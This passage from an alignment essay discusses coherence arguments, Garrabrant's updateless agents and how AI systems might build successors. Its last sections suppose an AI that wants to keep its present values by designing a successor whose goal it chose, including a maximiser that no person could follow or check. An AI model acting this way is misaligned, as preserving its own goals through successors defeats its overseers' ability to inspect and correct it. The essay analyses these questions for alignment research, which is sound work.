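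The argument is stronger than the exploitation argument in one respect, because the committee would gain from the agreement even if nobody tried to cheat it. But the argument depends on conditions that may not hold inside a mind. Something has to keep John to his promise when the anchovy arrives. People have the same trouble when they resolve in the morning to skip dessert and have to keep to it in the evening. The agreement also has to allow for changes in what a pizza is worth. If vegetarians often come by offering sausage pizza for mushroom, a committee that likes sausage best has a reason to hold on to mushroom until they come, but that reason weakens as time runs out.

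An agent may also lack a preference because it doesn't know enough or hasn't had time to think. It then has no opposed members who could reach a bargain, and it may do best to find out more.

The resulting utility function depends on which offers the committee expected. If anchovy offers were common and pepperoni offers rare, David would give up his veto for certain and John would keep his most of the time. If search shapes an agent for the trades in its training environment, the agent could therefore end up with complete preferences that suit only that environment.

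### Preferences about whole policies

Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, doubts that self-reform would lead agents to maximise expected utility. Bales mentions in passing that the exploitation argument may fail on his view. Garrabrant's objection to the independence axiom concerns what an agent does after it learns something.

Suppose someone who always predicts an agent's choices correctly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $1 million, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid her $50 had the coin landed tails. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for the $50. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an average of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent loses $50 by paying and gains nothing.

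After the coin lands tails, an agent that considers only the world where that happened will refuse to pay. Before the toss, it would have wanted to turn itself into an agent that pays. It is therefore not reflectively stable, meaning that it would choose to change how it makes decisions. Garrabrant argues that reflectively stable agents are updateless, which means that after they learn how the coin landed, they still care about the world in which it landed the other way.

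The usual defence of independence assumes that agents stop caring about outcomes that can no longer happen. Suppose an individual, like the lineage that faced good and bad seasons, prefers a 70–30 gamble between A and B to either one for certain. If the gamble gives it A, it now has A for certain and would rather have the gamble, so it pays a penny to try again. It does the same if it gets B, so it never stops paying. An updateless agent can't be exploited this way. It wanted its policy as a whole to give A 70% of the time, and the policy still does that after this particular gamble has given A, so the agent keeps what it got.

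Garrabrant claims only that agents like this needn't satisfy independence, though they may well do so. The $499,975 is an expected utility, which the agent maximises by choosing a policy rather than a single action. Nesov objected that an updateless agent chooses a policy once and then has no other choices for that one to be consistent with. He thought the theory still needed some notion of consistency, and that expected utility and updatelessness were each incomplete without the other.

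Garrabrant didn't expect machine learning to produce updateless agents by itself, at least not by the time people lose control of AI. He thought they might appear soon after systems could easily understand and change themselves. But Omohundro expected such systems to become expected utility maximisers. If Garrabrant is right, their ability to change themselves removes one of the main arguments for that outcome.

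### AI systems that build their successors

An AI that does not modify itself might still shape its successors. Bales thinks developers will probably use AI to make AI more capable, perhaps by having it generate training data or discover better training algorithms.

Successors made this way would still be products of search, as long as gradient descent set their weights. Much like a human developer, the AI could reward a successor for good results without knowing which goal the successor had learned.

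This gives an AI that cares about the future a reason to hesitate. A person who refuses the pill knows what it is supposed to do, but an AI that trains its successor has to accept changes it can't fully describe, and it may find out only later that the successor wants something else. The more the AI cares about its present values, the more it would gain from being able to build a successor whose goal it chose directly.

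For a successor to count as designed, the AI would need what a human engineer needs: a planner, a world model it understood and a utility function written in terms of that model. It could write the model as code, as language models already do for simple games, or analyse a trained network until it could explain how the network represents the world. Writing all the code wouldn't be enough, because people write the code for gradient descent without understanding the networks it produces.

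An AI might build a capable maximiser that it understands but no person could follow. That system would count as designed, so DragonGod's claim that nobody knows how to design one would then be out of date. People would be no safer, though, because they still couldn't check the system's goal.

An AI could also try to train a consistent successor instead of designing one, by rewarding it for making the same trade-offs across many unrelated tasks. If this worked, a capable expected utility maximiser would not have to be designed.
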